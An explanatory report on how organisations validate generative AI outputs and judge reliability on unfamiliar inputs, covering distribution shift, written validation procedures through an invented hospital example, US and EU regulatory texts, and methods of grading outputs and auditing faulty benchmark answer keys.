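# Validating the Outputs of Generative AI and Judging Its Reliability on Unfamiliar Inputs

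## What output validation is, and what makes an input unfamiliar

Output validation means checking, by a written procedure, whether the outputs of a generative AI system meet stated requirements for a stated use. Generative systems produce text, images, code or other content in response to an input, most often a written prompt. A bank that wants such a system to answer its customers has to decide whether the answers are good enough, and decide again when the system, the customers or the bank's own rules change. To validate the outputs, staff write down beforehand what counts as good enough, test against it and keep the evidence, rather than relying on impressions from a brief trial.

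The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000:2015, an international standard on quality management. Validation means confirming, through objective evidence, that something meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Whether a system passes therefore depends on its use. A system may be good enough to draft replies that a clerk reads before sending but not good enough to send them itself, even if it writes the same text. For each use, validators need acceptance criteria, which are measurable requirements, set before testing, that determine whether the system passes. For example, "at most 1 answer in 200 states a wrong fee" is an acceptance criterion, but "answers are helpful" can't be one until someone decides how to measure helpfulness.

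Validation passes or fails a whole system, meaning the model together with its settings, prompts, retrieved documents, tools and filters. A language model that misquotes fees from memory may quote them correctly once the bank's fee table is in its prompt, so a result for the model alone is of little use to the bank. Each result applies only to the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings, data sources and tools that the testers used. Reliability is how consistently a system gives acceptable outputs over a stated range of inputs and conditions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, as a model doing its intended job correctly and consistently, especially in difficult circumstances. That is the right aim, but testers can test for it only after they specify the range of inputs and conditions.

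### Validation, verification and benchmarks

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) distinguishes four terms that people in the field often use loosely. Evaluation is the broad term for any documented determination of whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. Verification is evaluation against a specification, to check whether the developers built what the client ordered. Validation is evaluation against the intended use, and it requires knowledge of the user's situation that verification does not. Testing is one method of evaluation, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for measuring some characteristic.

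A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the bank orders an assistant that replies within three seconds, in English, with a link to a help page. The supplier can verify all of that, but when a customer reports that their card has just been stolen, the assistant may still link to the page about ordering a second card. Ordinary software has this gap too, but it is wider for language models because no one can specify the right reply to every possible message. NIST also accepts that some requirements cannot be turned into testable criteria.

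A general capability benchmark scores models on a fixed set of questions, such as exam papers or programming problems, and helps a buyer draw up a shortlist. It isn't designed around a particular use, so a model that correctly answers 90% of exam questions on banking law may still misquote a particular bank's fees. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats and scoring rules, and actual use can differ from the benchmark in any of these. For example, answering multiple-choice questions marked against a key is a different test from writing free-form advice marked by a person, even on the same subject.

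The definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification are still not settled. NIST invited comments on how to define them when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August.

### Why generative systems are hard to validate

Generative systems lack three properties that make a payroll program straightforward to check in principle: each input has one right output, the program gives the same output every time, and the entry form limits what can go in.

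Many requests have more than one acceptable answer, which limits the use of an answer key. Two good letters to the same customer may have hardly a sentence in common. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers mostly study model uncertainty on trivia with a single short answer, such as who won a given Super Bowl, whereas much real use involves long responses to open-ended requests. Bad outputs are also hard to spot. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes generative failures as often silent, meaning that the model writes something fluent but wrong when declining would have been better.

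The same input can also produce different outputs. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and most systems then choose a token at random according to those probabilities. A single run of a test question therefore shows only one of the possible answers. If the assistant gets a certain question wrong one time in ten, a single run will miss the fault 90% of the time, and ten independent runs will all miss it about 35% of the time.

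Customers can also type anything. Wang and colleagues call a deployment open-ended when its designers cannot list or bound the possible shifts in advance. Validators can only sample the inputs customers might type, and NIST warns people who receive evaluation results to expect probabilities instead of certainty.

Finally, the organisation that validates the system often does not control the model. It may access the model over the internet from a supplier that can replace or retune it. The end user knows the requirements but lacks the technical insight of the developer, who seldom knows what the end user does with the model. NIST lists this split in knowledge among the obstacles to evaluation. It also regards evaluation results as time-bound, so testing has to continue after release.

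### Rare, new and reworded inputs

People use "unfamiliar" for inputs that have little in common, and the differences matter because the remedies differ.

A rare input is of a kind that occurs in use, but so seldom that the test set (the inputs on which the validators evaluate the system) has few or no examples. For example, a customer may write to a bank as executor of a dead relative's joint account. Banks have long handled such letters, but if 1 message in 2,000 is of this kind, a random test set of 500 messages has about a 78% chance of containing none. Tidying the data can make this worse. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who assembles a handwriting dataset and throws out the illegible characters, although people write some characters unclearly more often than others. A test-set builder who drops the messages that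 graders found confusing makes the same mistake. Validators can search the archive for more examples of rare inputs.

A new input is of a kind that did not exist, or that nobody foresaw, when the validators assembled the test set. Wang and colleagues give the example of a clinician who asks about a novel drug in a novel patient population, for which there are no past examples with known outcomes. In older machine learning, as Tamang and colleagues note, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs has no correct option when shown a fox. A language model is not limited to a fixed list of answers and may well answer a new question correctly, but earlier test results give the validator little reason to expect either a right answer or a wrong one.

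An input can have familiar content but an unfamiliar surface, for instance when it is reworded, contains spelling mistakes or includes a table pasted in as loose text. Even a few typos can lower a model's accuracy. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put single-character typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge and understanding, but left the instructions unchanged. With typos in only 5% of the words, averaged over five random placements, accuracy fell from 91.26% to 86.45% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, from 82.10% to 74.85% for GPT-4o mini and from 66.7% to 51.01% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5-thinking-nano lost accuracy even though most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typo. With typos in 75% of the words, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell to 68.78%, and more than half of that drop had already occurred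 at 5%.

These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and the size of the drop may differ for stronger ones. The result is still a reason not to assume that a clean test set represents what customers type. Validators can easily produce reworded inputs by altering questions whose right answers they already have.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs, or the right answers to them, in use and those in a reference set. It is a change in the whole stream of messages rather than a single odd message. In the standard notation, x is an input and y is the right answer to it. p(x) is how often each input turns up, p(y) is how often each answer is the right one, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer given x. Both Yang and colleagues and Zhao define the main types of shift by which of these change and which stay the same.

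In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. Suppose the bank tested its assistant on typed questions and then connects it to the telephone line. The assistant now receives transcripts of speech, which ramble and lack punctuation, but the right answer to any given question has not changed.

In label shift, p(y), the frequency of each correct answer, changes, while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each correct answer, stays the same. Suppose a language model sorts messages into fraud reports and routine requests, and correctly sorts 90% of the fraud reports and 99% of the routine requests. When 2% of messages are fraud reports, its overall error rate is about 1.2%. If a wave of fraud raises that share to 20% but the messages of each kind look the same as before, the model's accuracy on each kind doesn't change, but its overall error rate rises to 2.8%.

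In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2023 that is asked which team Messi plays for and may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. Inspecting inputs would not reveal the change, because the question is identical. A system that looks up current sources may answer correctly where the model alone fails. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that retrieval can supply facts that adjusting a model's parameters cannot, when those facts are absent from the data used for the adjustment.

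These definitions come from classification and fit free text imperfectly. When a prompt has many acceptable answers, p(y|x) spreads over all of them, and label shift is well defined only where outputs fall into recognisable kinds. The terminology also varies. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for any change in p(y|x), including new classes, while Zhao uses it for a change in a hidden nuisance factor, instruction or mechanism.

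A more practical danger is naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable really is, which Zhao considers the most common mistake. In the telephone example, if the transcription software sometimes turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the same text no longer calls for the same answer, so what looked like pure covariate shift has also changed p(y|x).

### Why "out-of-distribution" needs a reference set

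The usual technical term for an unfamiliar input is "out-of-distribution". In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal complain that researchers use the term ambiguously, so people may mistake progress in limited cases for general progress. They distinguish four kinds of data called out-of-distribution and ask researchers to state which scope of shift they mean.

For an image classifier with a known training set, an input was out-of-distribution if it belonged to none of the classes in the training data, and anyone with the data could check. Developers of large language models train them on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and often do not disclose what is in them. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that this makes it hard to define precisely which data the training left out. It suggests counting as out-of-distribution whatever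 is irrelevant to the main task or far from normal. That may be a useful filter, but it does not test whether an input is unfamiliar to the model. In a bank's assistant, it would flag a request for a limerick, which is familiar to the model, and could miss a question about last week's change to the overdraft rules, which is not in the training data.

Suresh and colleagues faced the same problem. They wanted inputs that were clearly out-of-distribution, so they trained a small model, with 25 million parameters, on machine-written stories. They expected the stories to contain no typos, so typos would be new to the model. They also call typos in questions to Llama and the GPT models out-of-distribution, which is less convincing because web text is full of misspellings. Accuracy did fall when typos were added to those questions. The typos were absent from the original benchmark questions, but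 similar ones were probably in the training data.

Even complete disclosure would leave some ambiguity, because developers train these models in stages. They pretrain a model on a broad mass of text, fine-tune it on examples of instructions and responses, and then train it further, often on human preferences. Wang and colleagues therefore call an input x out-of-distribution for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if its probability falls below a chosen threshold. A coding instruction in an unusual format can be familiar from pretraining but not from fine-tuning. If the model then fails, the problem is in following the instruction, and giving it more knowledge about code would not help.

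An input is unfamiliar relative to a particular set of data, so that set should be named. In validation, it may be the training data, the test set or, for systems that withhold doubtful answers, the calibration set, which consists of graded examples used to choose the confidence threshold for releasing an answer. An input can be covered by one set and not another. If the bank tests its assistant only in English, a question in Portuguese is outside the test set, though the model was probably trained on a great deal of Portuguese. The assistant may answer well, but the bank has no evidence that it does. Conversely, staff may write test questions about internal product codes that appear nowhere on the web. The codes are absent from the model's training data, but the bank has direct evidence of how the system handles them.

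The test set is therefore the most important reference for judging evidence, and unlike the training data, validators can read it. The training data matter for guessing where failures will occur, but they can also make a result look better than it is. Zhao observes that a model may look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

### When a test result carries over

A test result carries over to other inputs only under an assumption about how those inputs resemble the tested ones. Zhao writes the gap as an extra term. If P is the distribution behind the observed data, Q the distribution in use, and R the expected error of a predictor f, then

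R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ_{P→Q}(f),

where Δ is the price of moving from P to Q. A test on inputs from P estimates the first term on the right. A larger test estimates it more precisely and contributes nothing to knowledge of Δ.

A short proof shows that data from P alone cannot determine which answers are right under Q. Let A be a set of inputs that never occurs under P and sometimes occurs under Q. Suppose two worlds have the same right answers outside A and opposite ones inside it. Observations from P are identical in both worlds, so anyone who reasons from them alone must reach the same conclusion about A in both, and that conclusion is wrong in one of them. Zhao states this for learning algorithms, but it also applies to a person reading a test report. Suppose the bank's assistant fails on 2% of tested messages, and 5% of live messages are of kinds the test never covered. Even if it still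 fails on 2% of the other live messages, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 6.9%.

The best-known positive result, a bound by Ben-David and collaborators that Zhao reproduces, has the same dependence. For yes-or-no classification, the error in the new setting is at most the sum of three terms: the error in the old setting, a measure of how much the disagreement between available classifiers changes from the old inputs to the new ones, and λ*, the lowest combined error that any one of those classifiers achieves across both settings. The validator can estimate the disagreement term from unlabelled inputs, and there are several other ways to measure how much the inputs have changed. But λ* depends on the right answers in the new setting, which the validator lacks, so anyone relying on the bound has to assume that λ* is small.

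Such assumptions are often reasonable. The bank may have good reason to think that the right answer to a question does not depend on whether the customer types or speaks, or that a new savings account works like the old ones apart from its name and rate. It may also have the system pass unfamiliar messages to a clerk. The bank is then making an assumption about the component that recognises unfamiliar messages, so that component needs testing too.

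## What a written validation procedure contains

An assumption like the bank's helps other people only if someone writes it down. A written validation procedure records an organisation's assumptions alongside the requirements, the test and the evidence, so that someone who took no part in the testing can check whether the conclusion follows. Staff have to write several of these records before the test begins, because people who choose a pass mark after seeing the results rarely choose one that the system fails.

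In this invented example, a hospital uses a generative system to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital, which medicines the patient now takes and what should happen next. The system drafts 100,000 summaries a year, and the hospital tested it on 600 past cases before release. About 3% of the hospital's patients have a rare disease. They account for 3,000 summaries a year but only 18 of the test cases. Some months after release, the hospital opens a transplant clinic for patients unlike any in the test set.

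The Generative AI Profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) includes almost this case as an example of harm. A system invents part of a summary of patient information, and doctors who believe it make a wrong diagnosis or recommend the wrong treatment. The hospital's procedure, written out in brief, looks like this:

| Record | The invented hospital's entry |
|---|---|
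| Intended use | Drafting discharge summaries for adult inpatients; a doctor reads, corrects and signs each one |
| Excluded uses | Patients under 18; unsigned summaries; advice given directly to patients |
| Risk tier | High, because a wrong dose or a missing allergy can reach the patient's own doctor |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 6 of 600 drafts contain a serious error |
| Test set | 600 discharges, a random sample of last year's; 18 patients with a rare disease |
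| Configuration | Exact model version, prompt, sampling settings, and links to laboratory and pharmacy records |
| Graders | Two doctors from outside the project for each draft; a third settles disagreements |
| Results | 4 serious errors, each on file with its draft and notes; 2 in rare-disease cases |
| Known gaps | Most individual rare diseases; any ward or clinic newer than the sample |
| Independent review | The patient-safety office, which had no part in building the system |
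| Release decision | The medical director approves, provided that a specialist checks every rare-disease draft |
| Monitoring plan | A monthly graded sample; doctors' corrections and reading times; a named person who can switch the system off |

### Intended use and risk tier

NIST asks organisations to define the intended use with experts in the field. They should write down their assumptions, the setting where people will use the system, how people already use it and how they could foreseeably misuse it. The procedure should define excluded uses as carefully as the intended one. For example, a busy ward may start sending out unsigned drafts, or a nurse may ask the system to explain a diagnosis to a patient. The 600 test cases provide no evidence about either use, and unless the procedure excludes them, neither clearly breaks a rule.

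NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in its online software handbook, starts a step earlier, with projects assessing whether AI suits the problem at all. It advises managers to use AI only where explicit rules won't work. The hospital could apply this to parts of the letter. An ordinary program can copy the medicines list from the pharmacy record without inventing a dose.

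The risk tier determines how much testing and review the hospital must do. NIST suggests that organisations consider, among other things, harm to public safety, untruthful output, dependence on other IT systems, unequal effects on different groups and how much performance varies over time when setting tiers. A system's technical sophistication is a poor guide to its risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gives its examiners the example of a simple rules-based program with authority to start payments, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

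The hospital keeps the tier high, although by that reasoning the doctor's signature should lower it, since the system itself sends nothing. A doctor who has read two hundred good drafts may read the next one less closely. NIST lists this over-reliance, called automation bias, among the risks of generative AI. Without tiers, an organisation may test its discharge summaries no more thoroughly than its canteen menus, with fifty cases for each.

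NASA recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical software unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case, a document that sets out the hazards, the measures against them, the operating conditions and the remaining risk. In the same text, NASA states that no provable means yet exists to certify machine learning for safety-critical roles, but that a project can use AI in such a role if it develops and vets a plan. These statements are compatible if a safety case is an argument for accepting a known risk rather than a proof that there is none.

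### Acceptance criteria, test set and configuration

The hospital defines a serious error as a wrong, missing or invented statement that could change the patient's treatment. It allows at most 6 serious errors in a sample of 600, or 1%. It wants to rule out a rate of 2%, but sets the limit lower because a sample can by chance have a lower error rate than the true one. NIST suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds and review them as part of a "go/no-go" approval. NASA asks for probabilistic thresholds and a procedure for people to judge ambiguous cases. Neither gives a number. How many serious errors are tolerable depends on what happens after an error, which only the hospital knows.

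The definition needs as much work as the number. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* of July 2026, tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, state what they leave out and measure separate components separately. For the hospital, invented statements and omissions are separate components. A system that writes three-line summaries will invent very little and leave out a great deal, so a test that counts only false statements would reward it. If the hospital sets no acceptance criterion, whatever result it gets becomes the standard, and the team that built the system might be as satisfied with fourteen errors in 600 as with four.

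A ready-made test would have been cheaper than using 600 of the hospital's own cases, but like any general benchmark, it would not have been designed for this use. NIST also notes that common test datasets can contain wrong labels.

The record of the test set's origin lists who drew the cases, from which period, by what rule, and which ones they removed. If all 600 had come from one surgical ward in June, the headline result could look the same, and a reader without the record would assume it covered the whole hospital. The record also helps reveal contamination, which occurs when a system has already been exposed to the test material. The International Network notes that systems trained on a benchmark's contents or format may score higher than they would on unseen data. Private patient notes are less exposed to this than public benchmarks, but the developers may have used some of them while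 writing the prompt, and the hospital has to remove those cases from the test set.

Even a well-drawn sample covers some kinds of cases poorly. The 18 rare-disease patients don't represent rare diseases in general, because most of the many rare diseases are missing from the sample. A disease that affects 1 patient in 5,000 accounts for about 20 summaries a year, and the sample probably includes none of them.

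The configuration record identifies the system that was tested. NASA asks projects to keep versions of models, prompts, data, retrieval settings, guardrails, tool definitions and evaluation material. NIST suggests that an organisation's inventory include the underlying models, their versions and how they are accessed. Without this record, the hospital can't reproduce a failure that a doctor reports in March or tell whether the model that failed is the one it tested.

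The record should also include changes made during testing. Evaluators often adjust a prompt or a scoring guide after seeing early outputs, and the International Network asks them to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This matters for the hospital because if its developers revise the prompt eight times, using the same 600 cases each time, the eighth score partly measures how well they have fitted the prompt to those cases. The score would probably be worse on a fresh sample.

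### Graders, failures and gaps

The procedure has to record who decides which drafts contain a serious error and what instructions they were given. If next year's test finds eight errors instead of four, the system may have become worse, or the new graders may be stricter. The hospital can't tell which if it kept no record of the first graders' instructions.

If two doctors read each draft, that makes 1,200 readings. At ten minutes each, they would take 200 hours of doctors' time, so the hospital will be tempted to let a language model do the grading. The International Network asks evaluators to make that decision deliberately, because automation favours whatever a machine can easily score, and to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

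The results record should list every failure as well as the total. Four serious errors in 600 drafts is 0.7%, which is within the limit. The list of failures is more worrying because two of the four were among the 18 drafts about patients with rare diseases, and the other two were among the remaining 582. Eighteen cases are far too few to establish a rate, but if those proportions held in use, the 3,000 rare-disease summaries produced each year would contain about 330 serious errors, as many as the other 97,000. If the record had given only the overall percentage, the medical director would have had no reason to ask for a specialist's check.

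The record of known gaps is the easiest part to leave out, because it lists work that nobody did. NIST wants organisations to document the limits of generalising beyond the conditions under which they developed the system, keep track of risks they can't measure, and explain why they can't measure them. The hospital writes in this record that its sample provides almost no evidence about most individual rare diseases, and none about departments that did not yet exist.

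The entry becomes useful when the transplant clinic opens. Transplant patients take drugs that suppress the immune system, often in doses that doctors adjust repeatedly, and a summary that gives last week's dose could cause serious harm. A manager who consults the gaps record will see that the validation does not cover the clinic. Without that record, the clinic's staff would know only that the system had passed. NIST suggests that organisations moving a system into a new domain re-evaluate the risks and have a warning system that detects when people are using it where the earlier assumptions may no longer hold. The hospital needs this warning system as well as the record, since whoever plans a clinic may never think to consult the file on a drafting tool.

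### Review, release and monitoring

The people who built the system know it best, but they shouldn't have the last word on it, because they will often have an honest reason for thinking that a borderline error isn't serious. NIST asks for regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers, by independent assessors, or by both, and for evaluations as robust as the risk requires. In the hospital, the patient-safety office checks that the sample really was random, regrades some of the drafts that passed, and looks for failures that someone reclassified after the count. Without these checks, the medical director has only the developers' word that there were four errors.

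The release decision names a person, a configuration and any conditions. If an organisation omits it, a pilot on two wards can become a permanent service across the building without anyone having decided that it should. NIST suggests that evaluators share results with the people who have authority over release, and that organisations document the trade-offs and consider releasing in stages. It also asks for a plan to halt a system whose risk proves unacceptable. Writing that plan before release matters because switching the system off is difficult once the wards depend on its drafts, and the hospital may no longer have enough doctors' hours to write 100,000 summaries by hand.

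Testing before release reveals little about how doctors will behave once the drafts are routine. NASA therefore asks for a separate evaluation in production, with alerts, thresholds for drift, and "circuit breakers" that stop the system when it violates a safety limit. It also tells projects to measure human oversight, for example by tracking how often people override the system and how long they spend on the task. For the hospital, time spent may be the most informative measure. If most doctors sign within ten seconds, their review has stopped working as the main safeguard, whatever the model's error rate. A hospital with no monitoring plan is likely to discover this only after a patient is harmed. The plan also lists the events, such as a new model version, that require the hospital to test again.

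### How far the official texts reach

These texts largely agree on what should be documented, but they were written for different readers. NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, is the broadest. It is a voluntary catalogue of suggested actions, and NIST notes that not all of them apply to every organisation. To turn it into a procedure, a hospital would have to select the relevant actions and put them in order. NIST also said that later revisions would add further risks and considerations.

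NIST's other text, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), covers much less ground in more technical detail. NIST opened the draft for comment on 30 January 2026, with a deadline of 31 March. Its three groups of practices cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or evaluate AI, and accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. The document that the International Network published in July still linked to the initial public draft.

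The International Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, and left out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results, the two tasks on which the invented hospital most needs help. The advice on defining what to measure and documenting changes is useful to the hospital, but if it followed only this guidance, it would have a well-run test and no help deciding whether to release the system.

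NASA comes closest to a procedure, with a minimum set of six documents: an assessment of whether AI is suitable, an evaluation plan, reports on data quality and origin, a safety case, a security analysis, and a plan for substituting one model or supplier for another. The hospital's table has no equivalent of the substitution plan and would be better with one, because a supplier may withdraw a model at short notice and leave the hospital to validate a replacement after the old system is gone. NASA has no separate document for the release decision. Instead, projects review the safety case at key decision points.

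### The gap in US banking guidance

In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve jointly issued written guidance to US banks on validating models, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, announced the new text, and the Federal Reserve's counterpart is SR 26-2. The new guidance covers model development and use, validation and monitoring, governance, and vendor products.

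The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as producing text) from it because, they said, these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They also said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including both kinds.

One can read the exclusion as relief from rules that did not fit. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A credit model, for example, estimates how many borrowers will default, and the bank can later check that estimate against the actual defaults. An assistant that answers a customer whose card has been stolen produces no estimate, and the bank will have no later figure to check the reply against. The guidance also covers checks of conceptual soundness, meaning whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, but a bank that rents a language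 model over the internet can examine only a small part of its design. Applying the old methods anyway might have produced a lot of documentation but little knowledge.

American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* takes the opposite view, that the agencies left a gap. It objects that SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and does not say what replaces the old expectation. Examiners can still ask a bank how it tests and monitors such systems, because the bank must operate safely and soundly whether or not any guidance mentions them. They can also ask about its "effective challenge", roughly what the hospital gets from its patient-safety office. The bank can choose its answer, but it must have one. The article recalls that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, but that neither structure was designed to challenge anyone.

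The first reading is right about some of the methods but less convincing about the procedure as a whole, because little in the hospital's table requires the output to be a number. A bank could define how its assistant will be used, set an acceptance criterion, keep a list of failures and have outsiders review the result without waiting for a new theory of validation.

The second reading also needs qualifying, because the April guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. The OCC states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, and it is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. So the exclusion did not release generative systems from a rule that still binds credit models. Banks did lose a shared account of what good validation looks like, which matters most to a bank that has never done it before.

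On 4 November 2026 the OCC published part of such an account for its own examiners. *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework for examining how banks use AI. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. In a footnote, the OCC explains that the principles of the April guidance apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is more applicable to generative or agentic models. The framework has sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

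Four of the components bear directly on validation, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, summarises most of what they contain. Under model risk management, the OCC considers that some of the established principles may be instructive for generative systems. It adds that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work, for reasons that include non-determinism, the rate of change, and reliance on third-party or continuously updated models. The OCC thus accepts much of the case for relief, but it also brings back by reference some of what the agencies had set aside in April.

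The performance monitoring component covers both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Monitoring rare events is the framework's most useful idea for dealing with unfamiliar inputs, because a bank's assistant could answer 99% of messages correctly and still mishandle most reports of stolen cards. Tracking only the average would miss this. The OCC would have the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing depend on how material the use is. Documentation and auditability is a separate component, which the OCC groups with testing, vendor risk and internal audit as evidence that a bank's controls continue to work.

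Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The wording is also permissive. A bank "may" document what a system is designed to do, and its controls "could" grow stricter as the consequences of failure grow. Still, Morrison Foerster point out that the framework shows banks what examiners may consider. A careful bank will probably prepare for questions on those subjects, but it still has to work out for itself how many errors are too many.

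### Medicines manufacturing in the European Union

In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a proposed addition on artificial intelligence to the guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) that medicine manufacturers in the European Union follow. The draft covers models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and large language models, and it goes much further than the US banking agencies' exclusion because, under the draft, manufacturers should not use such models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

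The draft allows them in other applications, provided that qualified staff take responsibility for whether each output is suitable for its intended use. Under that wording, a manufacturer could have a language model draft training material for a person to check, but could not let it decide whether a batch of medicine is fit for sale. The draft could change after consultation, so a manufacturer has to check these limits against the text the Commission adopts.

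The draft prohibits generative systems in critical uses, which avoids the problem of validating them there. A manufacturer therefore could not use a generative system in such a role even if it had good evidence that the system made fewer mistakes than its staff. Validation is also difficult in the permitted uses, because it depends on whether the person checking the output would notice an error.

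## How outputs are graded, and how the graders are checked

Every figure in a validation record depends on the grading. The invented hospital recorded 4 serious errors in 600 drafts, but those are only the errors its doctors noticed. If both doctors missed an error, the draft counted as a pass. Validators can also compare outputs with a reference answer, run them, check their claims against source documents, or have another model grade them, and each method misses different errors.

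### Reference answers and faulty keys

The simplest method is to compare each output with an answer that someone wrote or approved beforehand. This works well where only one answer is right. For example, a program can check the medicines and doses in a draft against the pharmacy record. For the rest of the letter, the obvious reference is the summary that a doctor wrote for the same patient, but a good draft may share few sentences with it. Measures of word overlap allow for different wording, but they don't account for which words matter. "Allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" differ by only one word. And if the doctor left something out, a draft that includes it loses marks.

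Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. τ-bench, a benchmark from Sierra, tests whether an AI agent can serve simulated customers, change records in a database and follow a written policy. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues audited its airline and retail tasks in *SABER* (2025). In one airline task, the answer key requires the agent to send a $150 certificate to a customer whose flight was delayed. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. The audit found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, according to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, who tested agents on the other 26 in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They point out that a wrong key also distorts measures of confidence, because an agent that is sure of a right answer looks overconfident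 when the key marks it wrong.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, almost the same count as the first audit, which they did not yet know about. In nine tasks the answer key conflicted with the policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and eight had database or grading errors. When they dropped the faulty tasks, the share of tasks that an agent completed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models, so the original scores had substantially understated the agents' reliability.

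Kirgis and colleagues also had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for faulty tasks. Of the 25 that people had identified, GPT-5 found 23, with 12 false alarms, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24, with 9. That makes the models useful for a first pass over an answer key if a person checks what they flag. However, they were instructed to examine only runs that the benchmark had marked as failures, so the search could find keys that reject good answers but not keys that accept bad ones. The hospital should therefore have a doctor reread some of the drafts that matched the reference as well as those that didn't.

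### Running the output

Validators can run code against tests, or compare the state of a database after an agent's actions with the state it should be in. A proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. These methods need no judgement during grading, but someone has to decide beforehand what to check.

*Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic checks for agent tasks, covers 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 24 of them, all airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so checking the database can't distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing. Tests can also reject correct work. On 22 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench, another agent benchmark, the reference solution failed its own tests in the environment set up for the study.

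An output may pass every test and still not be good enough to use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an evaluation group, that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software fixes. Many of the objections were about readability and the project's own standards. Proof checkers have a similar limit, because a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

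The hospital can check only a small part of a discharge summary this way. A program can confirm that each date falls within the patient's stay, but not that the summary explains why a doctor stopped a drug.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

Graders can check text that draws on documents by splitting it into small claims and comparing each with the source. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) study an automated version in which one model splits the text and another scores each claim, so that doubtful claims can be removed before release.

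Suppose the hospital's system drafts this: "Mrs K came in with pneumonia and had three days of intravenous antibiotics. We stopped her ramipril because her blood pressure was low. She needs another chest X-ray in six weeks." Ramipril lowers blood pressure. The grader splits the three sentences into five claims, finds the relevant part of the record for each, and decides whether the record supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

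| Claim | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She came in with pneumonia | Admission note and X-ray report, both with this diagnosis | Supported |
| She had three days of intravenous antibiotics | Drug chart with doses on three days | Supported |
| The ward stopped her ramipril | Pharmacy record with a stop date | Supported |
| The reason was low blood pressure | Day 2 note that gives worsening kidney function as the reason | Contradicted |
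| She needs another chest X-ray in six weeks | Nothing | Unsupported |

Next, the grader decides how serious each fault is. The wrong reason for stopping ramipril is serious, because Mrs K's own doctor might restart the drug when her blood pressure rises, which could harm her kidneys. Nobody at the hospital recorded the advice about the X-ray, though it may be sensible. Finally, the grader lists everything in the record that the letter must include and checks the draft for each item. This check shows that the draft leaves out a kidney test due in a week.

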